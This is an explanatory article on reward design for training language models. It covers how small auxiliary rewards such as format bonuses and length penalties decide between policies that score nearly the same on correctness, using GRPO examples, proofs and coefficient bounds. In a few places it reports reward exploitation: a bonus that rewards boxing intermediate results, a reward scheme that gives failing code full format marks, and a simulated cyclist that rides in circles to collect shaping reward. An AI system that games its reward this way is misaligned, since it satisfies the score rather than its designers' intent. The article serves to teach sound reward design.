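# Small auxiliary rewards as tie-breakers between near-equal policies

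## Rewards, policies and near-equal answers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. For language models, designers usually build the reward from one large part, such as a point for a correct answer, and one or more small parts, such as a bonus for tidy formatting or a penalty for length. The large part is often equal, or almost equal, for several very different ways of answering. A small part can then act as a tie-breaker, determining which of them the trained model adopts.

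### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a prompt asks a model for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in two and a half hours, and tells it to put its working between a pair of tags. The model has four possible answers.

| Answer | Speed given | Working | Tags | Reward for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 km/h | two lines | present | 1 |
| B | 72 km/h | two pages | present | 1 |
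| C | 72 km/h | two lines | missing | 1 |
| D | 75 km/h | two lines | present | 0 |

A reward for correctness alone separates D from the other three and does nothing else. Most users would still prefer A.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and here the language model is the policy. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard vocabulary to text. The state is the prompt plus what the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a complete answer is an episode. The reward typically arrives once, at the end. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Some applications shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but nearly all language-model training sets that factor to 1, so the return is the final score. Because the model picks its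 tokens at random according to the policy, designers try to maximize the expected return, which is the average over many draws.

The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value among the field's practical pitfalls. In text generation, for example, the opening word of an answer earns no reward of its own, but its value is 0.93 if 93 percent of the continuations from it end at 72 km/h. Treating a whole answer as a single action is simpler and good enough for most of what follows. The value of A is then its score, 1.

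Write Q* for the action values when the policy from then on is the best possible one. The set of optimal actions in a state is every action that reaches the maximum:

A*(s) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a)

That is the definition Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses in a theoretical study of how rewards determine policies. In the example the set is {A, B, C}. The value gap of a worse action is the distance it falls short, Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, a), so D has a gap of 1 while B and C have a gap of 0. (Xu's term for it is the suboptimality gap.)

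The set can contain more than one action. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), another textbook, states that the optimal policy need not be unique, although all optimal policies share the same optimal value function. Under the correctness reward, a model that always gives A, one that always gives B, and one that chooses at random among A, B and C are all optimal. They have the same expected reward, but their users would have quite different experiences. Xu argues that this matters more for language models than for games such as chess and Go, because the route to a win is of little interest, while a language model's text is itself the product.

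Exact ties become near-ties when we compare habits instead of single answers. Over thousands of prompts, a habit of brief working might reach the right result 90 percent of the time and a habit of long working 92 percent, a small but real value gap of 0.02.

To separate A from B and C, the designer adds further terms. The primary reward is the part for what the designer cares about most, here correctness. An auxiliary reward is an added bonus or penalty for a secondary property, and its coefficient is the number that multiplies it before the addition:

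total reward = primary reward + coefficient × auxiliary reward

With a bonus of 0.1 for the tags and a penalty of 0.05 for long working, A scores 1.1, B 1.05, C 1.0 and D 0.1. All four scores now differ. A has the highest, and D, the wrong answer, still scores far below the others.

### How the training runs

Training starts from a model that already writes fluent text and sometimes solves the task. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes the core of the method in a few words: sample many answers and "upweight those that earn a high reward". In more detail, one training step goes like this:

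1. The current model writes several complete answers, or rollouts, to each prompt in a batch.
2. A program, or another model, gives each rollout a reward.
3. The training algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that rollout scored than a baseline.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and rollouts with negative advantages less so. Then it draws a new batch.

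*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes training its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all.

Algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. The critic is typically a full-sized language model, so it roughly doubles the memory needed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares rollouts for the same prompt. Yang and colleagues describe such critic-free methods as the default in language-model training, because sampling many answers to one prompt is easy and a critic requires substantial computing resources.

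For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Subtracting the group's mean makes the score relative. *OR Else* (2026) describes a positive advantage as marking a response above its group's average and a negative one as marking a response below it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts prompts with widely scattered rewards and prompts with tightly bunched ones on a common scale. (The division can also cancel the coefficient of an auxiliary reward, which needs its own section.) Every token of a rollout then receives the same advantage. The rest of the objective, which *DAPO* (2025) restates in full, contains a clipping rule that limits how far one round of updates moves the model, and a KL penalty for drifting away from the answer probabilities of a reference model.

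Suppose the four answers about the train form one group, scored for correctness only. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A, B and C each get an advantage of +0.58, and D gets −1.73, so training will make D rarer. A, B and C have identical advantages, so which of them the model ends up favouring depends on how often it produced each kind of answer to begin with, on chance, and on details of the algorithm. For example, *OR Else* notes that an earlier paper, which proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, found a bias in the original objective that can favour longer responses.

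The reward for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave equal weight to accuracy and format and had no term for language. The model improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition problems, but it also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. The base model had learned from text in both languages, and a correct answer earned the same reward whichever language the reasoning was in.

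### Why ties are so common

Right-or-wrong scoring makes ties unavoidable. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) writes the standard reward as 1 if the answer extracted from the rollout equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. With only two possible scores, at least two of any three rollouts must tie. In a group of eight, at least 12 of the 28 pairs tie, and the number is that low only when four rollouts are right and four are wrong.

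In the extreme case, every rollout in a group gets the same score. *LEEPS* (2026) calls this a zero-variance group. The GRPO formula then divides zero by zero, so *SCOPE-RL* follows the usual convention of setting all the advantages to zero. Other implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the advantages zero. The prompt then contributes to the update only through terms such as the KL penalty.

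Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, work out how often this happens. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, and rollouts are independent, a group of size G is unanimous with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, the chance that all succeed or all fail is under 1 percent when the model solves a prompt half the time (p = 0.5). It rises to 43 percent at p = 0.9 and 92 percent at p = 0.99, and by symmetry it is the same at p = 0.1 and p = 0.01. Hard prompts therefore produce unanimous failures early in training, and easy ones produce unanimous successes later. Ellison and colleagues measured how often groups had mixed results when they trained two small Qwen3 models on about 17,400 mathematics problems with groups of eight. Only 45.8 percent of groups contained both right and wrong answers for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 53.4 percent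 for the one with 4 billion. On logic puzzles, the shares were 37.2 and 42.8 percent. The remaining groups, roughly half or more in each case, had all right or all wrong answers.

Equal rewards in a sampled group do not show that two habits have equal expected reward. A habit that succeeds 95 percent of the time will still produce eight correct answers out of eight about two times in three, and its rewards in those samples are identical to those of a habit that never fails.

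Finer scoring makes ties less common but does not eliminate them. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trains a model on open-ended medical questions, where a judge marks each response against a list of criteria as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1) and averages the marks. An average over ten criteria can take only 21 values, and exact ties were frequent enough that the training method has a separate rule for them.

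### Why designers add small rewards

The obvious reason to add an auxiliary reward is that the designer wants the secondary property. Yang and colleagues list response length, adherence to a format, style, and grammar and readability among the usual targets. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with the mixed languages by giving the later model, DeepSeek-R1, a language-consistency reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. Formatting can also have a practical function, since a checking program may need the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, before it can mark it.

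A second motive is to recover the training signal lost to ties. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) train robot-control models and describe the binary reward as easy to check but "blind within an outcome", because every success gets the same score and so does every failure. At a success rate of 10 or 90 percent, a method that discards groups of eight rollouts that all succeed or all fail needs about 1.76 times as many rollouts per useful group as one that can use every group. They add 0.2 times a quality score between 0 and 1, which by default is higher when the robot knocks less hard into objects other than its target. Failures then score between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2, so the quality score ranks rollouts within each outcome but never puts a failure above a success.

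Some auxiliary rewards seem too large to call tie-breakers, judging by size alone. *ConRub-Med* applies a length penalty that starts after 6,144 tokens and grows to a full point at 8,192, which equals the difference between satisfying every criterion and addressing none of them. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 2.0 for a correct answer to a grade-school mathematics problem and up to 1.7 more for tags, structure, the presence of a number and a reasoning block that is not empty. In its programming task, passing all the tests adds 1.0, but a program that fails them can still receive the full 2.1 available for code that parses, is not trivial and is in the right tags. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the format reward had the same weight as the accuracy reward.

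Yang and colleagues describe reward shaping, the general name for such additions, as biasing a model toward desired behaviour without substantially altering the optimal policy. That description is hard to apply when many policies are optimal. In the train example, the bonus for tags doesn't change the best achievable correctness, but C is no longer an optimal answer. Whether this counts as altering the optimal policy depends on whether one compares correctness scores or the text of the answers.

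Any small reward therefore raises three questions: which policy wins once the reward is in place, how much primary reward is lost, and how suddenly the change comes. In the earlier example, long working is correct 92 percent of the time and brief working 90 percent. With a penalty of 0.01 on long working, it still wins, 0.91 to 0.90. With a penalty of 0.05, brief working wins, 0.90 to 0.87, and accuracy falls by two percentage points. DeepSeek's engineers accepted a similar loss, since their language-consistency reward made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. At a penalty of exactly 0.02, the best policy switches from always writing at length to always being brief, with no intermediate stage. If the two habits had been equally accurate, any penalty above zero would have been enough to make brief working win, and Xu proves that such jumps are a general feature of tied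 optima.

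## How a small reward breaks a tie

A reward determines the value of every action, the values determine which actions are best, and an optimal policy chooses among the best actions. Xu traces the effect of a small change in the reward through these three steps. The values change smoothly, but actions can suddenly drop out of the set of best actions, so the chosen policy can change abruptly.

### Values move only a little

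Xu measures the size of a change in the reward, written ‖R₁ − R₂‖, by its largest effect on any single action in any state. A bonus of 0.01 for tags is a change of size 0.01, however many prompts it applies to. The proofs assume a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k.

Optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the reward it earns now and the best that can follow:

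Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is an average over the possible next states. (In text generation the next state is simply the old text plus the new token, so there is nothing to average.) Now take two rewards that differ by at most δ, and let d be the largest difference between the values they produce. The first term contributes at most δ to d. The second contributes at most γd, because the maximum of a list cannot move further than the entry that moved most. So d ≤ δ + γd, which rearranges to

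d ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The values are Lipschitz continuous in the reward, with constant 1/(1 − γ). A reward change of 0.001 therefore changes any value by at most 0.01 when γ = 0.9, and by at most 0.1 when γ = 0.99.

Language-model training nearly always sets γ to 1, which makes this formula divide by zero. The conclusion still holds because answers have a maximum length. If the reward for each token changes by at most δ and an answer has at most T tokens, no value changes by more than Tδ. If only the final score changes, and by at most δ, no value changes by more than δ.

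### The set of best actions can shrink at once

In the train example, the correct answers A, B and C had a value of 1 and the wrong answer D had a value of 0. If every value changes by less than 0.5, D's value stays below the others. A small change in the reward therefore never makes a clearly worse action one of the best. Mathematicians call this property upper hemicontinuity.

The opposite guarantee, lower hemicontinuity, would mean that every action now in the set stays in it after a small change, or at least has a close neighbour there. This guarantee fails when actions are tied. A bonus of one millionth of a point for tags changes the set from {A, B, C} to {A, B}, because C is now a millionth of a point short of optimal.

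The optimal policy is much more stable when the best action is unique. Xu proves that if every state has a single best action, and this stays true for all rewards close to the current one, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. With a finite list of actions, the policy can't shift gradually from one action to another, so it stays the same until another action becomes at least as good as the original best one.

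Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) write in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* that the optimal policy tends to be piecewise continuous in the reward, with sparse discontinuities. In their example, an agent's reward is c times its position x, so it should go right for any positive c and left for any negative c. The two directions tie at c = 0, which is the only point where a small change in c affects the optimal policy.

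How rare the discontinuities are depends on where the reward comes from. *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues, 2025) studies problems that optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. Finite decision problems can be written this way. If the weights in the objective are drawn from a normal distribution and the feasible region is bounded, the solution is unique with probability 1. A reward drawn at random would likewise almost never leave two answers exactly tied. But designers don't draw rewards at random, and right-or-wrong scoring creates ties that put the training problem at a discontinuity. These ties are the cause, rather than the score's jump from 0 to 1. Xu notes that with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, every reward function is continuous in the technical sense, including one that takes only those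 two values.

### A proof that the policy can jump

Suppose two or more actions tie for best in some state s₀, and the current policy picks one of them, a₁. Xu wants a reward arbitrarily close to the original that makes another of them, a₂, the only best action. Changing the reward first and tracing the effects through all later states would be messy, so the proof starts with the desired values and then derives a reward that produces them.

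1. Start from the original values Q₀ and raise the value of a₂ in s₀ by ε, leaving the actions it tied with unchanged. Call the result Qε. (The general proof uses a smooth bump that also raises neighbouring actions by up to ε. With a finite set of tokens, raising a₂ alone is enough.)
2. Rearrange the Bellman equation so that the reward stands on the left: Rε(s, a) = Qε(s, a) − γ × E[max over a′ of Qε(s′, a′)]. Under this reward, Qε satisfies the Bellman equation. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Qε must be the optimal values for Rε.
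3. Compare the new reward with the old one. The first term has changed by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so ‖Rε − R₀‖ ≤ ε(1 + γ).
4. Check the ranking in s₀. Action a₂ now leads every action it used to tie with by ε, and it leads every worse action by at least the old gap. It is the only best action, and an optimal policy has to choose it.

As ε shrinks towards zero, the rewards converge on the original, but the optimal policy chooses a₂ for every positive ε and a₁ only at the limit (Proposition 2.9). The bound in the third step is loose. The first step only raises values, so the two changes partly cancel, and the true distance between the rewards is at most ε.

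Proposition 3.2, which Xu calls the tie-breaker effect, states that for any two tied actions a₁ and a₂ and any ε above zero, some reward within ε of the original makes a₂ strictly better than a₁. It repeats the construction with a raise of ε/(1 + γ), which keeps the new reward within that distance. Swapping the two actions gives an equally small change that favours a₁.

A policy that spreads its choices evenly over the tied actions does not escape. Proposition 2.10 measures how far such a policy moves, using total variation distance, which is the share of probability that has to shift to turn one distribution into another. With four tied actions, each starts at 0.25. After the change the chosen one has probability 1, so 0.75 has moved. For m tied actions the distance is

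(m − 1) / m

That is 0.5 for two actions, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. The size of the reward change doesn't appear in the formula. A bonus of 0.1 and a bonus of a billionth produce the same jump, and the jump is larger when more actions tie. (Xu also proves that a reward for randomness in the policy removes the discontinuity.)

### What an actual bonus selects

Xu argues from Proposition 3.2 that, in practice, a small bonus for a format such as JSON makes the formatted policy strictly optimal, and that behaviour can "snap" to it. Xu says a length penalty does the same for the shortest correct reasoning, and cites another team's length-control reward as an example.

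The proposition shows only that some nearby reward favours the chosen action. The reward constructed in the proof adds slightly more for a₂ in a single state and subtracts γε for the step that leads there. The subtraction offsets the state's higher value, so every earlier choice stays exactly as attractive as before. A real format bonus includes no such offset. It applies a fixed rule to every prompt and may not separate the two actions at all. In the train example, a bonus for tags gives A and B the same amount, so brief and long working remain tied.

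A bonus can also favour behaviour its designer didn't intend. Suppose a program adds 0.01 to the reward for each boxed result. An answer that boxes only its final result receives a bonus of 0.01, while one that also boxes three intermediate results receives 0.04. If both are always correct, the optimal policy is to box the intermediate results too. With no discounting, only the total reward over the whole answer counts, so going straight to the final box gains nothing by receiving its bonus sooner.

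To derive the condition that applies to an actual bonus, let P(π) be the expected primary return of policy π and X(π) its expected auxiliary return, both averaged over all prompts. With coefficient c, the policy's score is P(π) + cX(π). A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Two kinds of comparison determine which of these policies scores highest.

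- If two policies are both optimal for the primary reward, P cancels. The difference in their scores is c times the difference in X, and its sign is the same for every positive c.
- If one policy is optimal for the primary reward and another is not, the first has a definite lead in P. The bonus can offset at most c times the spread between the highest and lowest X. Among finitely many policies there is a smallest such lead, so a small enough c cannot overturn any of them.

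When the weight c on the auxiliary reward is positive and small enough, the best deterministic policies are those with the highest expected auxiliary return among the policies that are optimal for the primary reward. A randomised policy cannot score higher than the best deterministic one. A format bonus therefore selects policies by their average bonus over all prompts and whole answers. A preference at one chosen point in the text is neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to be selected.

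Friedlander and colleagues describe the general version of this result for linear programs, under the name exact regularization. If the added term is small enough, every solution of the altered problem still solves the original one. Among the original problem's solutions, the added term selects those that best serve the secondary aim, and finding them is what they call a selection problem. Their theory covers linear added terms, and an expected auxiliary return is linear when the problem is written as a linear program. In practice, however, nobody can determine how small the term must be without first solving the original problem.

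A "vanishingly small" coefficient must still be positive to break a tie. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains why for the KL penalty, which also breaks ties between fully correct policies, in favour of the one closest to the original model. When the coefficient is exactly zero, all these policies tie. Any small positive coefficient ranks them clearly, and the differences in score shrink towards zero with the coefficient but never change sign. Comparing the policies before setting the coefficient to zero therefore preserves the ranking.

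The selected policy is the one a lexicographic order would put first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines a lexicographically optimal policy as one that maximises the first reward and, among all policies that do so, also maximises the second. A weighted sum puts the same policy first but can rank the others differently. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) recalls the well-known result that a single number cannot in general reproduce a lexicographic order. In the train example, a lexicographic order ranks a model that always gives C, which is correct but lacks the tags, above one that gives A 99 percent of the time and the wrong answer D the rest, because the first model is never wrong. With a bonus of 0.1 for tags, the sum ranks the second model higher, by 1.09 to 1.00. A smaller bonus doesn't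 prevent such reversals, because for any positive coefficient c, a model that gives D with a probability below c, and otherwise A, outscores the one that always gives C. Both methods rank always giving A first, but a model in the middle of training is usually a mixture of this kind.

### Near-ties have a threshold

Xu's introduction extends the warning about tiny changes to actions of nearly equal value. The propositions cover only exact ties, and for near-ties the other theorem, the one about unique best actions, points the opposite way: a small lead protects the leading policy from small enough changes. A second policy overtakes it only when

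c × (X₂ − X₁) > P₁ − P₂

The right-hand side is the value gap, which was 0.02 in the earlier comparison of long and brief working. When the two sides are equal, the policies have the same total reward, and Xu's result applies.

Whether two policies tie exactly or only nearly can depend on what the model can learn. For example, a model might be able to answer 1,000 equally common prompts correctly. On 990 of them, using tags doesn't affect the mark. The other ten ask for code that contains the same tags, and the checking program misreads a tagged answer and marks it wrong. If the model can learn to leave out tags on those ten, using them and not using them tie exactly on the other 990. If it can learn only one habit for all prompts, there is a near-tie between never using tags, with 100 percent accuracy, and always using them, with 99 percent.

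| Bonus for tags | Best policy if the model can learn the exception | Best policy if it can learn only one habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | tags optional on 990 prompts; 100% correct | no tags; 100% correct |
| 0.005 | tags on 990 prompts; 100% correct | no tags; 100% correct |
| 0.02 | tags on 990 prompts; 100% correct | tags on all prompts; 99% correct |

For the first model, any bonus breaks the tie, and it is harmless below one point. For the second, the threshold is 0.01. The theory assumes that each prompt has its own independent solution, but language models share their parameters across all prompts, so what they learn on one prompt affects the others.

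Whether an auxiliary reward outweighs the value gap depends on its total over an answer, which can be far larger than the figure in the reward formula. For example, a penalty of 0.00002 per token comes to 0.02 over 1,000 extra tokens, enough to overturn a lead of one percentage point in accuracy.

Some near-ties don't produce a noticeable jump. Suppose a model can shorten its working by any amount, and accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster. If it keeps a fraction x of the working, its accuracy is 0.9 − 0.4(1 − x)². With a penalty of c times x, the best fraction to keep is 1 − 1.25c. A penalty of 0.04 shortens the working by 5 percent and lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.899, while a penalty of 0.08 shortens it by 10 percent and lowers accuracy to 0.896. The optimal length changes gradually, and every penalty, however small, lowers accuracy. (Text comes in whole tokens, so the length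 really changes in very small steps.) Behaviour therefore jumps from one style to another only if the styles are separate alternatives, such as tags or no tags, with nothing useful in between.

An algorithm that learns values from samples will also rarely estimate two equal values as exactly equal. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat actions as tied when their estimated values lie within a set tolerance. To guarantee a lexicographic optimum, the tolerance has to be above zero and below the smallest difference in value between two actions. They call this condition quite strong, because in general nobody can work out the upper limit in advance. If the tolerance is too large, the algorithm treats a real loss of primary reward as a tie.

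### The optimum and the path to it

All these results describe the best policy for a given reward, but training may not reach it. Xu acknowledges that the analysis is static, while practical algorithms add constant noise from sampling and small batches of data. Xu also lists the lack of systematic empirical tests as a limitation, although the paper includes some training runs.

When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, many policies can be fully correct, and the course of training strongly affects which one it reaches. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) study this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. They found a feedback loop in GRPO. A correct answer that the model already gives more often appears in more rollouts, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes more likely still. For two correct answers, the expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio is proportional to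 the difference between their current probabilities. They tested this on a toy policy with a small set of possible outputs, three of them correct. Probability concentrated on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all outputs began equally likely, one correct output still took over, and chance determined which one.

This drift can outweigh a small bonus. In a simple policy-gradient method, the expected push on an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model gives a correct answer without tags 80 percent of the time, a correct answer with tags 10 percent, and a wrong answer 10 percent. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and tags add 0.01, so the optimal policy always uses tags. The average reward is 0.901. The plain correct answer gets a push of 0.8 × 0.099, or about 0.079, and the tagged one gets 0.1 ×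 0.109, or about 0.011. Training therefore moves the model towards the plain answer at first, and away from the optimal policy.

The push on the plain answer reverses only once the wrong answers are gone. If the plain answer then has probability 0.9 and the tagged answer still has 0.1, the push is 0.0009 towards the tagged answer and the same amount away from the plain one. This is nearly ninety times weaker than the push the plain answer received at the start. A bonus one hundredth the size would need about a hundred times as many steps to make the same change.

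*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) explains the general cause of the slowdown. It proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the rewards of the model's answers to it have a small standard deviation, and that the same holds for PPO. In the example, the standard deviation falls from about 0.3 to 0.003 when the wrong answers disappear. Optimisers such as Adam don't solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch together and the prompt's share of it stays negligible. The calculation is considerably different for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation for each prompt separately.

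The process can stop altogether if the tagged answer is too rare. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in less than 1 percent of groups of eight rollouts. In the remaining groups, no rollout earns the bonus, so the model gets no information about it.

The feedback loop can take one style from a modest lead to near-total dominance without any bonus, so a sudden change of style during training is weak evidence that a small reward has moved the optimum. Stronger evidence would come from runs that differ only in the bonus, with enough repeats to separate its effect from chance.

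## How small an auxiliary reward must be to stay secondary

A policy that does worse on the primary reward can have the higher total reward if the auxiliary reward more than makes up the difference. To rule this out, a designer needs a limit on the auxiliary reward's coefficient that holds for every pair of policies.

### The size condition

Let ΔX be the difference between the highest and lowest expected auxiliary scores that any policy can reach, and let g be the smallest value gap the designer wants to protect. One policy can gain at most c × ΔX on another through the auxiliary reward, where c is the coefficient. A policy that trails the best one by g or more therefore cannot win if

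c × ΔX < g

For a format bonus that pays once per answer, ΔX is 1, so a coefficient of 0.01 protects every gap larger than one percentage point of accuracy. A length penalty has a much wider range. If answers can run from 100 to 8,100 tokens, ΔX is 8,000 tokens, and the penalty has to stay below 0.00000125 per token to protect a gap of one percentage point. (The L1 length-control method, which penalises each token of deviation from a requested length, faces the same arithmetic.)

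The same reasoning limits the damage even when nobody knows the gaps. Suppose π* is the best policy for the primary reward P alone, and π_c is the best policy for the sum P + cX. Since π_c has the highest sum,

P(π_c) + cX(π_c) ≥ P(π*) + cX(π*)

and so the loss of primary reward, P(π*) − P(π_c), is at most c × ΔX. With a format bonus of 0.01, the optimal policy gives up at most one percentage point of accuracy. The bound applies only to the optimum, and a training run that stops elsewhere can lose more.

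### Three strategies and a penalty per token

Suppose a model can solve a set of problems in three ways, A, B and C. The last four columns of the table give the total reward at different penalties per token.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Tokens | No penalty | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.00006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.90 | 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
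| C | 0.84 | 500 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Any penalty between 0 and 0.00004 per token selects B. The penalty is a tie-breaker in this range because B's answers are half as long as A's and no less accurate. Above 0.00004, the penalty selects C, whose answers are another 1,500 tokens shorter but six percentage points less accurate, so it now trades accuracy for length. The limit is the accuracy gap between B and C divided by the tokens saved, 0.06/1,500.

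The size condition is stricter. ΔX is 3,500 tokens, so the condition guarantees safety only below 0.06/3,500, or about 0.000017. It covers the case where C has to beat only A, the longest strategy, but here C also has to beat B, which is just as accurate as A and much shorter. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a designer who knows the strategies can exceed this limit.

The optimal policy changes abruptly at both ends of this window. At zero, A and B tie, so any small penalty on length selects B and any small bonus for length selects A. At 0.00004, B and C tie, and any further increase selects C, which cuts the length from 2,000 tokens to 500 and accuracy from 90 to 84 percent. Between these two values, changing the coefficient doesn't change the optimal policy. A designer who doubles the penalty from 0.00001 to 0.00002 and finds no harm therefore has little evidence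 about the effect of doubling it again.

The jump between B and C does not show in total reward either. As the penalty rises, the best attainable score falls continuously, and at the threshold B and C both score 0.82. The designer can see the jump only by tracking accuracy and length separately.

The exact limit is also hard to measure. If the accuracies of B and C come from 1,000 sampled answers each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.03 to 0.09, so the true limit could be anywhere from 0.00002 to 0.00006. The tie between A and B may also not be exact. If A is really right 90.2 percent of the time, A wins at penalties below 0.000001, and the window for B starts there instead of at zero.

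### When accuracy rises smoothly with length

A model can usually choose among many lengths. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, write accuracy as a function of length, Acc(L), and describe it as an S-curve that rises up to some length L* and is nearly flat beyond it. With a constant penalty λ per token, the model maximises Acc(L) − λL. At the best length the derivative of this expression is zero, so

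dAcc/dL = λ

At the best length, one more token would add exactly as much expected accuracy as the penalty subtracts from the reward. Beyond L*, expected accuracy barely changes with length, so any positive penalty makes the best length shorter than L*. Liu and colleagues conclude that a constant penalty always reduces accuracy to some extent.

That conclusion depends on the curve bending smoothly. Strategies A, B and C lie on a curve with a corner at B, because accuracy rises by 0.00004 per token from C to B and then stays flat from B to A. Any penalty below 0.00004 per token therefore makes the model choose B, with no loss of accuracy. On a smooth bend, as in the earlier example of gradually shortened working, any penalty lowers accuracy, but the loss starts very small and grows faster than the penalty. A length penalty therefore barely reduces accuracy where the curve is flat, but reduces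 it much more as it pushes the model onto the slope.

A smooth S-curve can also produce a jump. Suppose accuracy at L tokens is 0.9 / (1 + e^(−(L − 2000)/400)), which is below 1 percent at zero tokens, 45 percent at 2,000 and close to 90 percent at 4,000.

| Penalty per token | Best length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | about 3,200 | 86% |
| 0.00028 | about 2,700 | 77% |
| 0.00029 | 0 | under 1% |

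Between the last two rows, the best policy switches from long reasoning to none at all. At a penalty of 0.00029, a length near 2,700 tokens, where the slope equals the penalty, is only a local optimum, and its total score is lower than that of writing nothing. The early tokens add too little accuracy to offset their penalty, so reasoning is worthwhile only if it is long enough to reach the upper part of the curve. Training that moves in small steps from long answers might stay at the local optimum for some time.

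Liu and colleagues propose rewarding length early in training and penalising it once accuracy stops improving. They offer a proof that this schedule does at least as well as a constant penalty. But the proof compares the two resulting lengths using the schedule's final coefficient, for which the schedule's length is optimal by definition. If both methods end with the same coefficient, they have the same optimum. Any advantage of the schedule would have to come from what happens during training, such as the model discovering solutions before long answers are penalised.

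### One coefficient for many prompts

The accuracy curve differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose accuracy at length L is 0.9 × (1 − e^(−L/s)), so that the shortfall from 90 percent shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with every s tokens. The best length is where the slope of this curve equals λ, and the shortfall there is s × λ. With a penalty of 0.00004 per token, the best length for an easy prompt with s = 200 is about 950 tokens, and the shortfall is 0.8 percentage points. For a hard prompt with s = 2,000, the best length is about 4,800 tokens and the shortfall is 8 points. The same penalty therefore reduces accuracy ten times as much on the hard prompt, even though the model writes about five times as many tokens there.

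Sometimes no single coefficient does what the designer wants. Suppose the designer would accept losing 0.2 points to shorten answers, but not 2 points.

| Prompts | Long answers | Short answers | Tokens saved | Short answers win above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.2% correct | 99.0% correct | 500 | 0.000004 |
| Hard | 62% correct | 60% correct | 8,000 | 0.0000025 |

The penalty must exceed 0.000004 to shorten the easy answers but stay below 0.0000025 to protect the hard ones, so no single value does both. The hard answers shorten first because each of their tokens adds less accuracy, even though shortening them loses much more accuracy in total.

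If the easy prompts had exact ties, any positive penalty would be enough to break them, so there would again be a window of workable penalties. The top of that window would be the lowest limit on any prompt, which, among thousands of prompts, may be too low for the penalty to have a noticeable effect in training. If even one prompt has a smooth curve, no penalty is strictly safe.

A uniform penalty equalises the accuracy gained from the last token across prompts, so if the model is at its optimum, no other division of the same total number of tokens would give more correct answers. This suits a designer who values every correct answer equally and has a fixed computing budget. A designer who wants to remove only useless tokens needs a different rule. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, O1-Pruner, for applying one penalty to every sample, which often lowers accuracy because some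 problems need more steps. Other methods vary the penalty with correctness or estimated difficulty, but Liu and colleagues consider difficulty hard to estimate accurately.

### Shaping that leaves every tie in place

One kind of added reward needs no size limit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced what the field now calls potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. A step from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

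F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, shows what this prevents. A cyclist pays 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. One move forward and one back now earn a net 1 point, so without discounting the cyclist does better by going round forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened. Their simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards the goal but paid no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the start.

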